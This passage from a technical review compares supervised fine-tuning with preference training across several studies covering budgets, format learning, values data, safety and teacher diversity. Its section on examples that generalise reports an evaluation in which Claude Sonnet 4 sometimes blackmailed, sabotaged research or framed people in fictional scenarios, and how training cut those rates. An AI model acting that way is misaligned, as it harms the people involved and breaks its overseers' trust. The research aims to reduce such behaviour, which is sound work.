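They also read 50 of the students' answers to test problems. The base model often gave a bare answer, even though it was instructed to number its steps. After DPO on 10,000 pairs, its answers averaged 568 characters instead of 289, but it didn't follow the format and was hardly more accurate. After fine-tuning on 1,000 answers and then DPO on 9,000 pairs, it followed the format and averaged 446 characters, close to the training answers' average of 457.

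In one example, a pair of heels costs $33, a second pair costs twice as much, and a pair of boots costs $5 more than both pairs together. The boots therefore cost 33 + 66 + 5 = $104. The base model answered $200 without showing any working, and the student trained only with DPO repeated the same meaningless line several times. After SFT on 1,000 answers, the student laid out the steps properly but subtracted the $5 instead of adding it. The student trained with SFT and then DPO got $104. This single example suggests that SFT taught the format and DPO then helped with the reasoning.

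Raghavendra and colleagues attribute the problem to the distance between the base model's usual style and the required one, since DPO penalizes moving far from the reference model. Lowering $\beta$ helped only slightly. The preference pairs may also have contributed, because both solutions in a pair would usually have had numbered steps. The candidate solutions came from a copy of Llama 3.1 8B already fine-tuned with SFT on 1,000 mathematics answers.

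DPO can't learn much from what two answers have in common. Suppose that every answer has one format $f$, such as numbered steps or a bare number. The student's probability for an answer is then $\pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \pi_\theta(f \mid x)\,\pi_\theta(y \mid x, f)$. If the chosen and rejected answers share a format, the first factor cancels from the difference of log-ratios in the DPO loss:

$$s_\theta(x,y_w) - s_\theta(x,y_l) = \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x, f)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x, f)} - \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x, f)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x, f)}.$$

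The loss therefore does not directly train the student to use the format more often. The SFT loss does, because it includes $-\log \pi_\theta(f \mid x)$ for every example. Because the format is the same for every problem, a few hundred answers may be enough to teach it. Zephyr's failure without SFT looks similar, because the student never learned the chat format.

The all-DPO budget in mathematics also relied on SFT, because the model that generated the pairs had been trained on 1,000 SFT answers that the budget didn't count. A student fine-tuned on 1,000 SFT answers would start out close to that model, so the pairs would be nearly on-policy for it but not for the base model.

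### What answers and judgements cost

Comparing the two methods by number of examples assumes that an answer and a preference cost the same. When GPT-4o produced the data for the mathematics task, an answer cost $0.0023 and a preference $0.0011, so $10 would buy about 4,300 answers or 9,100 preferences. For human annotators, Raghavendra and colleagues cite estimates of $0.50 to $1.00 per answer and $0.67 per preference.

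Judging two answers cost half as much here as writing one, even though it can take a model more computation. This is probably because providers charge less for text a model reads than for text it writes. Preference pairs were already the better purchase for large budgets at equal prices, so a lower price strengthens the case for them. Raghavendra and colleagues simulated several price ratios for mathematics and instruction following, from answers costing ten times as much as preferences to preferences costing five times as much as answers. Spending most of the money on SFT paid off only when the budget was small or answers were much cheaper than preferences.

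These prices leave out the cost of training, which can matter when the annotator is a model. Raghavendra and colleagues put it at about $0.00001 per example, but their figures of $1.75 for an hour and 10,000 examples in that hour give nearly $0.0002. Wang and colleagues measured about $0.0003 per example for DPO on an 8-billion-parameter student, over a quarter of the price of a GPT-4o preference. They also found that DPO takes two to three times as much computing time per example as SFT. When they used computing time alone as the budget for mathematics, the near-optimal range shrank to essentially a single split for the smaller students.

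Annotating even the largest number of examples in the study with GPT-4o would cost only $22 to $46, so a developer could afford plenty of both kinds of data. The trade-off matters much more when people do the annotation, because 20,000 examples would then cost $10,000 or more.

### A study in which DPO leads at every size

*Margin Dynamics for Large Language Model Alignment* (Xu, Seyfioglu and Bouyarmane, 2026) reports a very different pattern on MATH, a benchmark of competition problems.

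| Method | 100 examples | 500 examples | 7,500 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 44% | 61% | 72% |
| DPO | 67–71% | 74% | 78% |

DPO's lead falls from about 25 points to 13 and then to 6. The lead is largest at the dataset size where Raghavendra and colleagues found that SFT alone did best.

Xu and colleagues explain the lead with a simplified model that can give only two answers, one right and one wrong. Let $p$ be the probability of the wrong answer, $\eta$ the learning rate, and $\Delta$ the amount by which training has widened the gap between the two log-probabilities. Then $p$ changes at these rates:

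$$\text{SFT: } \frac{dp}{dt} = -2\eta\, p^2(1-p), \qquad \text{DPO: } \frac{dp}{dt} = -2\eta\,\beta\,\sigma(-\beta\Delta)\; p(1-p).$$

SFT doesn't train on the wrong answer. It lowers that answer's probability $p$ only by raising the probability of the right one, and this effect fades quickly as $p$ gets small. DPO lowers $p$ directly, so its effect fades more slowly. But SFT is faster as long as $p$ is greater than $\beta\,\sigma(-\beta\Delta)$, which starts at 0.05 with the $\beta$ of 0.1 used in these experiments. The simplified model therefore predicts that DPO gains an advantage once the wrong answer is already rare. This doesn't by itself explain why DPO's lead is largest with the fewest examples.

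The starting model is a more likely explanation. Xu and colleagues used Qwen3-8B, which had already been through post-training (the version without it is Qwen3-8B-Base). It could already write worked solutions and solved 37% of MATH problems, so it had no cold start to overcome. Raghavendra and colleagues started from base models, and their students also benefited from preference pairs once a small amount of SFT had taught them the format.

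The two studies also count examples differently. Xu and colleagues built their main dataset from problems that each had one correct and one incorrect solution. If they trained the SFT student on the correct solutions, DPO had the same data plus a wrong solution to each problem. In *Balancing the Budget*, every pair replaced an answer to another prompt.

The amount of training probably matters too, especially at 100 examples. Xu and colleagues ran their main experiments for at least 1,000 steps, even on small datasets. If they did the same with 100 examples, they trained DPO on each pair at least ten times, at four times the learning rate Raghavendra and colleagues used for DPO. DPO may need more passes over a small dataset than it got in *Balancing the Budget*.

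It's also unclear what the percentages measure. Elsewhere in the paper, held-out accuracy means the share of 100 problems for which the student gives the correct solution a higher probability than the incorrect one, so the student doesn't have to solve anything. If the table uses this measure, it tests almost exactly what DPO trains for, and random guessing would score 50%, which is higher than SFT's score with 100 examples. As noted in the previous section, a student that classifies answers well doesn't necessarily write good ones. With only 100 test problems, each score would also have a standard error of 4 or 5 points, so the 6-point lead at 7,500 examples could be noise.

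Xu and colleagues also compared the methods on IFEval, where the student has to write its answers. DPO beat SFT by 2.0, 0.8 and 1.6 points on three models of 8 or 9 billion parameters. This small but consistent lead looks more like the modest gains in *Balancing the Budget* than the 25 points on MATH.

The source of the pairs could also matter, since solutions from Qwen3-8B itself would suit DPO better than another model's, but the paper doesn't name the model that wrote them. The task seems less important because, although MATH is harder than GSM8K, the cold-start failures were mainly about format, which has little to do with difficulty. The starting model probably explains why DPO worked without SFT, and the measure and the extra training may explain why its lead was so large. Repeating the experiment with Qwen3-8B-Base and scoring the solutions the students write would test this fairly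 directly.

### Whether a thousand answers are enough

Many developers believe that about a thousand good examples are enough for SFT. The idea goes back to *LIMA* ("Less Is More for Alignment", Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023). It has held up fairly well for format, since 1,000 answers were enough to fix the cold start in mathematics, but less well for the best score a student can reach.

In *Balancing the Budget*, SFT kept improving well past 1,000 examples. The paper also cites Raghavendra's earlier work, *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* (2024), which found that gains from more SFT data follow a power law. Under a power law, each further improvement takes a much larger increase in data than the last, and there is no threshold at which the data become sufficient. Wang and colleagues cite *LIMA* as finding that fine-tuning needed about 2,000 examples before its results became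 stable.

Gorbatovski and colleagues tested how much SFT a student needs before preference training. They trained Llama 3.1 8B on seven fractions of UltraChat, the collection of GPT-3.5 dialogues that Zephyr used, from 1% (2,079 dialogues) to 100% (207,865). They then applied DPO and seven related methods to each student, using the same set of about 61,000 preference pairs each time. On a version of AlpacaEval that corrects for answer length, students trained on 5% to 10% of the dialogues reached at least 95% of the score of students trained on all of them.

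That is 10,000 to 21,000 dialogues, at least ten times *LIMA*'s thousand but far fewer than the full dataset. At that point, SFT made up about 15% to 25% of all training examples, close to the best splits in *Balancing the Budget*. The choice of method mattered more with less SFT. When SFT used 1% to 5% of the dialogues, DPO and IPO (a similar method that also uses a reference model) tended to do better than the others.

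These experiments changed the number of examples but not their variety, which may matter more in open-ended chat than in a task with a single format. A larger dataset also can't make up for mediocre answers. Llama 3.1 8B scored only 10.3% after SFT on all 207,865 dialogues. In a separate experiment, Gorbatovski and colleagues used only the preference dataset. The score was 6.7% after SFT on the chosen answers and rose to 23.4% after adding DPO on the pairs. But the pairs came from the same dataset as Zephyr's, so the critic was again stronger than most of the models that wrote the answers. The experiment doesn't show how well the student would have done with 10,000 answers from GPT-4.

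## Teaching values by example, with and without preference pairs

In mathematics and summarization, people largely agree on which of two answers is better. Developers also use SFT and preference training to teach values, where the better answer depends on whose norms the model should follow. In *From Normative Frameworks to Alignment Data*, Sencar, Beka and colleagues (2026) trained a model to follow a framework drawn from Islamic ethics, theology and law, and measured how much preference pairs helped beyond example answers alone. Under this framework, the model should reason from Islamic sources where they are relevant, separate scholarly consensus from legitimate disagreement, and leave people a choice where the tradition does.

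### How the experts built the data

Seven experts, in three teams, worked on the data for about a year. An expert entered a question and saw answers from three models side by side, one a commercial frontier model and two that the project hosted itself. The expert rated each answer great, acceptable or unacceptable, and kept the question only if at least one answer was unacceptable. The training prompts are therefore mostly questions that models tend to answer badly, and don't represent what users usually ask.

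For each question they kept, the experts wrote an answer from scratch, edited a model's answer or adapted material from other sources. This produced 2,782 answers to 2,546 different prompts. A model wrote about a fifth of the answers, which the experts approved without changes.

The preference pairs needed almost no extra work, because the experts had already marked the unacceptable answers. Each pair combined one of these with an approved answer, which an expert had written in 91% of pairs. The 5,386 pairs covered 2,243 prompts, all of which were also in the SFT data. The pairs therefore mainly added examples of unacceptable answers, with no new prompts and few new good answers.

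The student was a version of Gemma 3 4B, a small open model from Google, with extra pre-training on Arabic and English text. Sencar and colleagues mixed the experts' data into a general training set of about 2.9 million SFT examples and 195,000 preference pairs. The experts' data made up roughly 0.1% of the examples and 3% of the pairs. They trained a baseline without the experts' data, a second model with the experts' answers, and a third with both the answers and the pairs. All three also went through DPO on the general pairs, so the experiment tests the value of the experts' pairs, not of DPO itself.

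### What 150 questions can show

The three team leads each wrote 50 new questions, this time without checking whether models failed on them. Each lead then judged the answers to all 150 questions without knowing which model had written each answer.

| Comparison | First model wins | Second model wins | Tie | Both fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline vs. answers | 14.4% | 51.3% | 19.8% | 14.4% |
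| Baseline vs. answers and pairs | 12.7% | 45.8% | 22.8% | 18.8% |
| Answers vs. answers and pairs | 20.9% | 28.0% | 36.4% | 14.7% |

The experts' answers made a large difference, considering that they were only one in a thousand SFT examples. Adding the preference pairs gave the third model a small lead that was not statistically significant (p = .166).

To calculate this, Sencar and colleagues took the majority verdict on each question and left out ties, double failures and questions on which the leads split three ways. They don't say how many questions remained, but a 30–22 split would give exactly this p-value and fits the other percentages. With 52 questions, the third model would have needed 33 wins to reach the usual threshold of .05. If its true win rate on these questions were 58%, as in a 30–22 split, a test of this size would miss the difference about three times out of four. Detecting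 it 80% of the time would take about 260 questions with a clear winner, or roughly 750 questions including those left out.

A 30–22 split is compatible with a true win rate anywhere from about 44% to 70%, so the result can't show that the pairs were useless. It suggests that they added less than the answers had, since the model trained on the answers beat the baseline in 78% of the judgments that picked a winner.

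The leads also often disagreed with each other. Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 when judges agree no more than chance would predict and 1 when they always agree, was 0.18 when they compared the baseline with the model trained on answers. It was only 0.04 when they compared the two models trained on the experts' data, and such low agreement makes a small real difference even harder to detect.

Answer length complicates the larger result. The baseline's answers averaged 152 words, while those of the two models trained on the experts' data averaged 340 and 335, and longer answers won more often. The framework asks for context and explanation, so some of the extra length is intended, but the leads may also have rewarded length for its own sake. Length can't explain the result for the pairs, because the two trained models' answers were about equally long.

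### Judging one's own questions

The leads might have favoured the new models on their own questions, which they had probably written with their team's training answers in mind. This table shows how often each lead preferred the model trained on the experts' answers to the baseline.

| Judge | Team 1's questions | Team 2's questions | Team 3's questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team 1's lead | 64% (own) | 18% | 24% |
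| Team 2's lead | 94% | 44% (own) | 36% |
| Team 3's lead | 82% | 38% | 62% (own) |

Sencar and colleagues pooled all three model comparisons and found no consistent bias when they compared each lead's verdicts on their own questions with their verdicts on the others'. Team 1's lead favoured the new models more on their own questions, and the other two favoured them less. But everyone favoured the new model on Team 1's questions, which raises the other two leads' figures for questions they didn't write. Comparing different judges on the same questions avoids this. On the questions from Teams 2 and 3, the team's own lead preferred the new model more often than either colleague did. Team 1's lead didn't do so on Team 1's questions, but was the strictest judge overall.

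So there may be a small bias, but it doesn't account for the result. On other teams' questions alone, the model trained on the experts' answers still beat the baseline by 48.7% to 15.0%, compared with 56.7% to 13.3% on the leads' own questions. The pairs' small advantage is also about the same on both sets of questions. A bias that all three leads share is harder to rule out, because no outside expert took part. The leads had shaped the framework and supervised the training answers, so they may have preferred answers that resembled their own.

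The gain was largest on Team 1's questions and smallest on Team 2's. Team 1 supplied half the training prompts and wrote nearly all of its answers itself, while Team 2 took 47% of its answers unchanged from models and often asked the same question in different words. Better answers and better prompt coverage could both explain the difference. Team 3 supplied the fewest prompts but wrote about 90% of its answers, and the gain on its questions fell in between. This slightly favours answer quality as the explanation, although the teams also covered different topics.

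### Do people judge better than they write?

Sharma and colleagues limited their conclusion to AI feedback because people may judge answers better than they write them. In their view, people who write training answers in bulk have little incentive to write well and may not know enough about the subject, but they may still prefer a long, detailed answer when they see one. This difference would explain why RLHF has improved on SFT so reliably.

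*Are Human-Aligned Models Models of Humans?* (2026) studies this gap by comparing two ways of training on the same human-written answers from StackExchange and a similar collection. Giving every answer equal weight teaches the model how people write, while giving more weight to the answers people preferred moves it towards what they like to read. The Reddit summaries in the previous section also fit this argument, since preference training took the student far beyond what its SFT data had taught it.

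Sencar's experts should have had a much smaller gap between writing and judging, because they knew the subject, could consult sources, and could start from a model's draft whenever it was good enough. Preferences added little to their carefully written answers, as Sharma and colleagues' explanation predicts. The proposed explanation based on a gap between teacher and critic predicts the same result, because the same experts filled both roles.

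This is a weak test of the argument, though. Most pairs contained an answer that an expert had already written for the SFT data, so the experts could rarely choose an answer better than they could write. No model was trained on the experts' pairs alone, so the results don't show whether the pairs would be enough without SFT on the experts' answers. A better test would have the experts compare two answers from the model already trained on their examples, and then train it on their choices.

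A human judge, like GPT-4 in the chat experiments, can only choose among the answers on offer. *Aligning Language Models with Demonstrated Feedback* (2024) reports a small experiment in which one of its authors wrote four example emails and judged 500 pairs of the student model's answers. The paper's method, DITTO, treats each example as better than whatever the student currently writes, and trains on these pairs with the DPO loss. DITTO with four examples worked better than DPO on the 500 judged pairs. The student's usual answers were too far from what the author wanted, so choosing the better one taught it little. Fine-tuning the student on the examples before sampling the pairs helped, but DPO on 500 pairs still did worse than DITTO. The experiment involved only one person, who had helped develop the method.

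DITTO also shows that automatically generated preference pairs can improve on training with good examples alone. In a study with 16 other people, who wrote their examples with the help of GPT-4 drafts, DITTO won 68.8% of comparisons, while SFT on the same examples won 55.5%. But DITTO keeps sampling new rejected answers from the student as the student improves. In a separate test on imitating authors, its win rate fell from 70.1% to 57.3% when all the rejected answers were sampled at the start. Sencar's rejected answers were generated before training and came partly from other models, which may be one reason the pairs helped so little.

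### Pairs that differ in values

Preference training might also leave values unchanged because the two answers in a typical pair express much the same values, as Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) argue in *Value Drifts*. They asked models 550 questions on 11 contested topics, such as immigration and abortion, and used GPT-4o to classify each answer as supportive, neutral or opposed. SFT changed these stances quickly. On immigration, training a 3-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on WildChat, a set of real conversations with chatbots, raised the share of neutral answers by 38 percentage points, mostly within the first tenth of training. SFT on Alpaca, a synthetic dataset, instead raised the share of supportive answers by 15 points.

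Further training on two popular preference datasets had less effect. Their chosen and rejected answers differed mainly in length, tone and style. Bhatia and colleagues call the resulting changes minimal, which slightly understates them. On climate change, PPO raised support by 20 points, and SimPO, a relative of DPO that needs no reference model, raised it by 27. Both increases exceed the 15 points that SFT on Alpaca added to support for immigration.

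They then generated pairs in which one answer supported a position and the other opposed it. When the supportive answers were marked as preferred, DPO raised support for immigration by 53 points. When the labels were reversed, DPO moved the model only part of the way towards opposition, which was rare after SFT. PPO barely changed the model in either case, though it had more effect when the KL penalty was weaker.

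This can't be why Sencar's pairs helped so little, since the experts had rejected answers for departing from the framework. The small share of expert pairs in the DPO data is a more likely reason. The two studies also used different measures. Bhatia and colleagues recorded only which side an answer took, while Sencar's judges put factual accuracy first and also considered completeness and reasoning.

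Google DeepMind's *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties* reports a similar pattern in a large commercial model. Most of Gemini's safety-related traits seem to come from pre-training and SFT rather than from later stages such as reinforcement learning, though the team doesn't claim this holds for other models.

### Examples that carry over to new situations

If SFT largely determines a model's values, the choice of examples matters a lot. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of training Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 on several kinds of examples. Their evaluation used fictional scenarios in which the model could pursue a goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime. Before the extra training, it did so 22% of the time.

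| SFT data | Tokens | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Similar scenarios in which Claude behaves well | 30 million | 15% |
| The same, with Claude explaining its ethical reasons | about 30 million | about 3% |
| A larger set of the same kind | 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

The first row is surprising because Claude behaved well in every one of about 10,000 examples, in situations much like those in the test, yet the student still misbehaved 15% of the time. One likely reason is that Claude had written these examples itself and already behaved well in most such cases, so they mostly taught the model to write what it would have written anyway. If it already behaved well 78% of the time, raising that to 100% would reduce the SFT loss by only $-\log 0.78 \approx 0.25$ for an entire example of about 3,000 tokens.

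Google DeepMind's *Why Do Naive SFT Filters for Safety Properties Fail?* also reports that removing bad examples from SFT data often works surprisingly poorly. When Kutasov and colleagues selected examples with the preference model that Anthropic used for RLHF, the results were even worse. They think the model's ratings of behaviour were unreliable in these unusual situations, so judging the examples was not easy here.

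To get the explanations, Kutasov and colleagues gave Claude instructions, such as to be open about its uncertainty and to oppose deception, then removed them before training. The student thus learned to do by default what it could already do when told. It exceeded its own average without a stronger teacher because the instructions had improved the answers it learned from. They conclude that reasons matter more than actions. But the explanations also differed more from Claude's usual answers, so the student had more to learn from them, whatever their ethical content.

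The advice data worked with about a twenty-eighth as many tokens as the larger set of scenarios, even though the user faced the dilemma and Claude only gave advice. It also generalised better. In a broader automated audit, the model trained on advice had the best overall score for misaligned behaviour, while training on scenarios like the test didn't reduce misbehaviour. The quality of the answers was crucial. Claude wrote each one with instructions to follow its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how it should act, and then revised it with the relevant passage at hand. Without the revision, misbehaviour in the original test was 19%, barely below the starting rate.

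Training on data other than example answers also helped. In a separate experiment, training on documents about the constitution and stories about well-behaved AIs cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. In tests on a smaller model, the benefit of the constitution documents lasted through later reinforcement learning. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) found that two models could learn different values from identical fine-tuning examples if they were first trained on different documents about how they should behave. What a student learns from an example therefore depends partly on what earlier training taught it about the reasons for the behavior shown.

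Kutasov and colleagues worked mainly with two sizes of Claude and don't fully understand why these methods work. They also didn't compare their SFT data with preference pairs built from the same prompts, so the results show which examples work best but not whether examples work better than pairs.

### Factuality, safety and diversity

Janiak, Moska and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Alignment Methods*, compared SFT with several preference methods on LLaMA 7B. For most criteria, a larger Llama model compared the students' answers with reference answers. All the methods were about equally factual on familiar kinds of instruction, and DPO and KTO did best on new kinds. Janiak and colleagues say that SFT's factuality generalized worst, but their figures show a larger drop for PPO on two of the three new test sets. Most preference methods reduced diversity on a measure that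 compares the meaning of repeated answers to the same prompt, but the differences were small in an average of this and two other measures.

The differences in safety were much larger. The table shows how often each student answered harmful requests with harmful information, at a sampling temperature of 1. The first test set resembles the safety training data, and the other two are new.

| Method | PKU-SafeRLHF (familiar) | BeaverTails | DataAdvisor |
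|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 19.5% | 58.1% | 91.3% |
| SFT, best of 16 answers | 8.0% | 45.3% | 73.9% |
| ORPO | 8.5% | 41.6% | 45.8% |
| KTO | 4.0% | 28.6% | 34.3% |
| PPO | 5.2% | 17.9% | 2.0% |
| DPO | 1.5% | 11.0% | 2.4% |

The comparison that puts preference training far ahead of SFT is unfair, because the SFT student learned only from general instructions while the preference methods also used safety data. Choosing the best of 16 SFT answers with a reward model that had seen the safety data helped only modestly. If the SFT student were equally likely to answer each DataAdvisor prompt safely, 16 attempts would include at least one safe answer for about 77% of the prompts. So either the student almost never answered many of the prompts safely, or the reward model often failed to pick the safe answer.

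ORPO comes closest to the missing comparison, because it adds a preference term to the ordinary SFT loss and used the same safety data. It generalized much worse than DPO, and Janiak and colleagues suggest that the SFT part of its loss may be the reason. This is some evidence that a model learns less about handling new kinds of harmful request by imitating safe answers than by contrasting safe answers with unsafe ones. But ORPO also differs from DPO in its preference term and learning rate, so its result doesn't show how well SFT on the safe answers alone would generalize.

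The order of training may explain much of the apparent conflict with the studies that credit SFT. Sencar and colleagues supplied the experts' answers during SFT, so the student had already learned most of what the preference pairs could teach before it trained on them. Janiak and colleagues used safety data only in the preference stage. To separate the effect of the method from the effect of training order, researchers could train two students from the same starting model, one on the safe answers with SFT and the other on the matching pairs with DPO.

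## One teacher or several: the diversity and coverage of synthetic data

In most of the experiments so far, one model wrote nearly all of a student's SFT answers. If that model tends to answer a prompt in much the same way each time, this could explain why imitation and preference training often produce similar results and why neither improves the student much.

### How much a pair of similar answers can teach

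A student can quickly learn to imitate a teacher whose answers vary little. Suppose the teacher gives answer B 90% of the time and answers A and C 5% each. Its entropy is about 0.39, compared with 0.95 for the earlier teacher that split its answers 20%, 60% and 20%. The student soon learns to give B, and most further samples repeat it.

Comparisons between such answers also teach little. Differentiating the DPO loss for a single pair gives

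$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L} = -\beta\,\sigma\big(-\beta\,[s_\theta(x,y_w) - s_\theta(x,y_l)]\big)\,\Big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)\Big].$$

If the two answers are identical, the last bracket is zero and the student learns nothing from the pair, whichever answer the critic marks as better. Two independent samples are identical about 82% of the time when they come from the 90% teacher and 44% of the time when they come from the more varied teacher.

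Long answers rarely match word for word, but the tokens before the first difference cancel in the same way and contribute nothing to the gradient. When two answers differ in wording but are equally good, the critic's choice is close to random, and the effects of many such pairs roughly cancel (a later section describes a control experiment of this kind). The size of the difference matters less than whether the critic can judge it, so two solutions that differ only in the final number can still make a useful pair.

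This explanation only partly fits the chat experiments. Sharma and colleagues paired a teacher's answer with a weaker student's. The two answers were probably easy to tell apart, yet GPT-4's feedback added little after SFT on GPT-4's answers. Low diversity is a more plausible reason for a tie when both answers come from the same teacher, or from a student that already imitates it closely. A direct test would run both SFT and DPO on answers from one teacher and from several. The experiments below don't do this, but they test whether narrow data limits how well a student can perform.

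### Adding teachers without adding examples

*Selecting Diverse SFT Traces Improves Post-RL Generalization* (Zhang, Wu and Li, 2026) varied the number of teachers while keeping the total number of solutions the same. The teachers were open reasoning models that solved synthetic puzzles whose answers a program can check. After SFT on these solutions, every student went through the same reinforcement learning, which rewarded each correct answer.

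In one set of runs, Qwen3-1.7B learned from one to five teachers on puzzles from either 16 or 399 environments, each of which generates one kind of puzzle. The student then went through reinforcement learning on the training problems of OMEGA, a mathematics benchmark. The table shows the share of 265 new OMEGA problems that the student solved at least once in 64 attempts. These problems combine skills in unfamiliar ways.

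| Source of SFT puzzles | One teacher | Best result | Five teachers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 environments | 37.4% | 48.3% (two teachers) | 46.4% |
| 399 environments | 34.0% | 50.9% (four teachers) | 47.2% |

Several teachers were better than one, but five weren't better than two or four. The drop from two teachers to five was larger after reinforcement learning on a different set of tasks, when average single-attempt accuracy on four other mathematics benchmarks was 30.4% with two teachers and 21.5% with five.

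A separate experiment compared twelve teachers with one. Each student trained on twelve solutions to every prompt, and reinforcement learning used Enigmata, another collection of puzzles. The results below are from 64 attempts at each of 125 problems.

| SFT before reinforcement learning | Problems solved | Share |
|---|---|---|
| None | 16 | 12.8% |
| Twelve solutions per prompt from one teacher | 35 | 28.0% |
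| Twelve solutions per prompt from twelve teachers | 44 | 35.2% |

Most of the improvement came from SFT itself. The extra teachers added nine solved problems, which is a small difference between two training runs.

Nearly all the conditions in the study had only one run. Only a side experiment had three runs per condition, and its results varied by 0.2 points with the smallest set of tasks and 1.2 points with the largest. These results were measured before reinforcement learning, which may add more noise. Zhang, Wu and Li also report that students with several teachers beat students with one in all 56 comparisons on OMEGA, but these comparisons are not fully independent, because they come from eight multi-teacher students and two single-teacher students, each scored at seven numbers of attempts.

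The larger Qwen3-4B gives stronger evidence. Using twelve teachers instead of one raised its Enigmata score by about 18 points. With the number of teachers held fixed, going from 16 to 399 environments raised the score by at most 6.4 points, and by less than half a point when there were twelve teachers. Varied solutions therefore helped more here than a wider range of prompts, although 16 kinds of puzzle may already have covered much of what the test required.

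### Solving more problems or solving them more reliably

A student can improve by solving problems it couldn't solve before, or by solving the same problems more often. On OMEGA, the average advantage of several teachers over one grew with the number of attempts. It rose from 4.9 points with one attempt to 10.2 with 64 when the puzzles came from 16 environments, and from 3.2 to 15.4 when they came from 399. This suggests that having more teachers helped students solve new problems.

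On more familiar mathematics, the advantage of extra teachers shrank instead as the student was given more attempts. After reinforcement learning on mathematics problems, the advantage averaged 12.8 points with one attempt and 4.1 with 64. Qwen3-4B shows the same pattern on MATH-500, a 500-problem subset of MATH. With puzzles from 16 environments, using twelve teachers rather than one raised its accuracy on a single attempt from 34% to 65%, but raised the share of problems it solved within 64 attempts only from 81% to 83%. The student with one teacher could already solve most of these problems occasionally, so the extra teachers mainly made it more reliable.

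These students were limited to 8,192 tokens per answer, which could have lowered the scores of those trained by a long-winded teacher. When a second evaluation allowed four times as many tokens, students with twelve teachers still did better in 15 of 16 comparisons, so the limit isn't the main reason for their advantage.

The identity of the teachers is harder to rule out as an explanation. Zhang, Wu and Li added teachers in a fixed order, so the single-teacher runs in the sweep always used DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B. If the second model was a better teacher, adding it would have helped even if variety made no difference. The twelve-teacher mixture also beat Qwen3-14B as sole teacher, which makes this explanation less likely. But they did not train a separate student on each of the twelve teachers alone, so the best of them might have matched the mixture.

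### Choosing varied solutions from one pool

Zhang, Wu and Li avoid this problem by choosing two training sets of the same size from one pool of solutions. They use simple rules to split each solution into steps and label each step, for example as calculation, checking or backtracking. They then represent each solution as a vector based on the frequencies and order of these steps, along with other features of the text. One set contains solutions whose vectors are far apart, and the other contains solutions whose vectors are close to the average.

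The varied set did better even when a single model, Qwen3-4B-Thinking, had written the whole pool. After the same reinforcement learning, models trained on it scored 3.4 to 6.2 points higher on ten mathematics benchmarks with eight attempts per problem, for training sets of 10,000, 25,000 and 50,000 solutions. So one teacher can supply useful variety if a developer samples enough solutions and chooses among them.

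On new kinds of puzzle, OLMo3-7B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, scored 16.9 points higher with varied solutions than with solutions close to the average. Across all the test puzzles, the student with varied data solved 1,133 that the other student missed, while the reverse happened on 53. But a set of solutions close to the average is deliberately narrow, and few developers would choose one. On three public datasets, the varied set improved average scores by a relative 1.2% to 10.8% over random selection and several other selection methods. That would raise a score of 50% to between 50.6% and 55.4%.

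The selected sets may also differ in prompt coverage. In the puzzle experiments, the method chose solutions from the whole pool rather than separately for each prompt, so solutions close to the average may have come from a smaller range of puzzles. In the comparison with twelve solutions per prompt, both students saw the same prompts, but their teachers differed. Because each design rules out an explanation that the other leaves open, the two together are more convincing than either alone.

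### Why reinforcement learning benefits from variety

The reinforcement learning method in these experiments, GRPO (group relative policy optimization), compares a student's attempts at the same problem. It reinforces attempts with above-average rewards and discourages those below average. If all the attempts succeed or all fail, they have the same reward and the student learns nothing from it, much as DPO learns nothing from two identical answers. With eight attempts that each succeed with probability $p$, the chance of getting both successes and failures is

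$$1 - p^8 - (1-p)^8.$$

This is about 8% when $p$ is 1%, 57% when it is 10% and 99% when it is 50%. Two students with the same average accuracy can therefore learn at very different rates. A student that always solves half the problems and never solves the rest gets no mixed groups, while one that solves every problem half the time almost always gets them.

Zhang, Wu and Li propose that varied solutions help by making more problems occasionally solvable before reinforcement learning starts. They tested this by having each student attempt 64 mathematics problems eight times each. The student trained on varied solutions had slightly lower average accuracy, but it had mixed results (some attempts right, some wrong) on 35 problems, compared with 30 for the other student. This fits their explanation, but a difference of five problems is weak evidence. A stronger test would remove prompts from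 one student's reinforcement learning until both students had mixed results on the same number of prompts, then check whether the advantage disappeared.

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *TelecomGPT-R1*, found a similar reversal between the two stages. They trained a nine-billion-parameter model for telecommunications engineering, using either one teacher with a generic prompt or several teachers with methods suited to each kind of source. TeleMath and TeleLogs test calculations and fault diagnosis, respectively.

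| SFT data | TeleMath after SFT | TeleMath after RL | TeleLogs after SFT | TeleLogs after RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One teacher, generic prompt | 72.0% | 65.2% | 59.0% | 72.9% |
| Several teachers, matched methods | 68.0% | 75.0% | 42.0% | 75.0% |

The single teacher produced better scores after SFT but worse ones after reinforcement learning. Wang, Wu and colleagues attribute this to teacher diversity, but the two datasets also differed in how the teachers wrote and checked their reasoning. For example, the multi-teacher set used code to verify mathematical steps. The result still supports the idea that a student's score after SFT can be a poor predictor of its gain from reinforcement learning, though the final difference on TeleLogs is only about two points.

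### Different teachers for the same chat prompts

If several teachers mainly help the reinforcement learning that follows, mixing them should do less for SFT alone. Feuer and Hegde (2025) tested this in chat in *WILDCHAT-50M*. They had more than 50 open models, with 0.5 to 104 billion parameters, respond to the same set of over a million real conversations. They then fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on 250,000 conversations from each of six teachers.

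| Teacher | AlpacaEval 2 | Instruction following (IFEval) | Knowledge (MMLU-Pro) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 72B | 41.0% | 37% | 30% |
| Jamba 1.5 Mini | 25.1% | 26% | 29% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 24.9% | 34% | 31% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 21.1% | 38% | 33% |
| Qwen2 7B | 17.3% | 29% | 30% |
| Command R+ | 13.4% | 28% | 32% |

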